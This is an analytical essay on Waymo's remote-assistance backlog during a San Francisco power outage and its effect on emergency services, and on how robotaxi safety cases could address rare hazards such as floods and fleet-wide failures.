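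Waymo (2026) gave a detailed account of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger service. San Francisco's transportation agency responded with another, on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments, in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | First dark signals detected | Waymo |
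| 3 p.m. | Waymo begins returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 5 p.m. | Requests to remote staff rise far above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo stops it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue near a fire, and is still on hold at 5:53 | SFMTA |
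| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. The stops totaled at least 53 hours. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic and congestion from the power cut caused some of them, and that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of them. Its staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city documented at least four.

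The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency workers, including one that lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA cautions that its records can't fully separate the robotaxis' effects from those of the power cut. The delayed ambulance is still a clear case of harm to emergency service, and crash statistics would not include it.

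Average staffing levels don't explain the backlog. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute on average over the 11 hours. Even if every crossing had prompted a request that took two minutes to answer, about 21 workers could have kept up, and Waymo had around 70 on duty worldwide in February 2026. The requests may have been bunched into a short period or taken much longer than usual. Waymo also sends each request only to workers certified to handle it, so fewer than 70 may have been available. When requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the queue grows, and the waiting cars add to the traffic that makes other cars ask for help.

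Clearing such a jam is harder than answering each car in turn. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. That requires someone to look at the whole street. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. He was probably right about the backlog, but Waymo had also chosen to make its cars ask for confirmation at dark signals. The company said it had set this up early in its deployment and was adjusting it for a larger fleet.

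Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These are sensible fixes for a power cut, but the July 4 gridlock suggests they don't solve the wider problem of many cars getting stuck together. Since July, California law has required operators to connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

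Remote help could also come after the car has reached floodwater, unless the car slows early. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that the average answer takes a matter of seconds, and a car at 40 mph covers about 590 feet in 10 seconds. The transmission delay matters much less. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), it is about 150 milliseconds each way for staff in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Even in 250 milliseconds, a car at 40 mph travels only about 15 feet.

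Wrong advice from remote workers is a bigger concern. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, collects assurances from every company that its cars would ignore dangerous instructions. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality." Waymo checks before each software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths. But the worker who misjudged the Austin school bus answered a question about the bus and didn't suggest a path. A car can compare a suggested path with what its sensors detect, but if it is unsure whether a bus is loading children and asks a worker, it has little to check the answer against.

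Remote help can also be unavailable. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the December power cut disrupted cellular networks as well as traffic lights. Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Under the same rule, a robotaxi would have to leave an intersection before waiting for help. Tesla instead lets remote staff drive a stuck car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. That could clear a blocked lane faster than a tow truck, but only if the connection works and a worker is free.

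### What a safety case should show about a rare hazard

A safety case can't wait for enough flood injuries to measure a rate. It can set a limit on the harm it will accept and work backward to the failure rate the cars must achieve:

$$\text{highest acceptable failure rate} = \frac{\text{acceptable serious injuries per mile}}{\text{encounters per mile} \times \text{injuries per failure}}$$

Suppose Waymo decides that floods may add no more than 0.0021 serious crashes per million miles, which is 1% of the human rate. If its cars meet impassable water once every 2 million miles and one failure in 10 causes a serious injury, they can fail in no more than about 4% of encounters. By the rule of three, about 70 independent tests without a failure would support that limit. In a city where cars meet impassable water once every 200,000 miles, the limit falls to about 0.4%, which takes about 700 tests.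 The operator should therefore estimate the encounter rate separately for each city.

The safety case should list the depth, current, lighting and road type in each test, so that an outside reviewer can see which floods it covers. It also needs evidence that simulated water affects the sensors as real water does. Some tests should take place on a track with water of known depth.

The safety case should also check whether its protections fail together. Suppose a weather trigger misses 20% of floods, and cars drive into 10% of the floods they meet. If the two failures are unrelated, cars would drive into 2% of all floods. But the storms that the trigger misses may also be the ones with the heaviest rain and the worst visibility. If cars drive into 40% of the floods in those storms, they would drive into 8% of all floods, four times as many, even though neither protection is weaker on average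 than the operator thought.

Most of these measures address individual cars, but the power cut caused a failure across the whole fleet. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. SFMTA's proposal is more specific, asking the state to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and exercises with city agencies to test them. It also wants companies to give cities the time, place and length of long stops, information that Waymo normally treats as confidential.

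Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for its rulemaking to address, because the company had already identified improvements. The city has the better argument. Waymo's fleet is growing, and the company says that its cars ask for help less often per mile as the software improves and that it will adjust staffing accordingly. That makes sense on a normal day, but in an emergency that makes most of the cars ask at once, a larger fleet with fewer workers per car would fall behind sooner. A safety case should therefore include a test in which hundreds of cars ask for help in the same few minutes, and report how long the last one waits and where.
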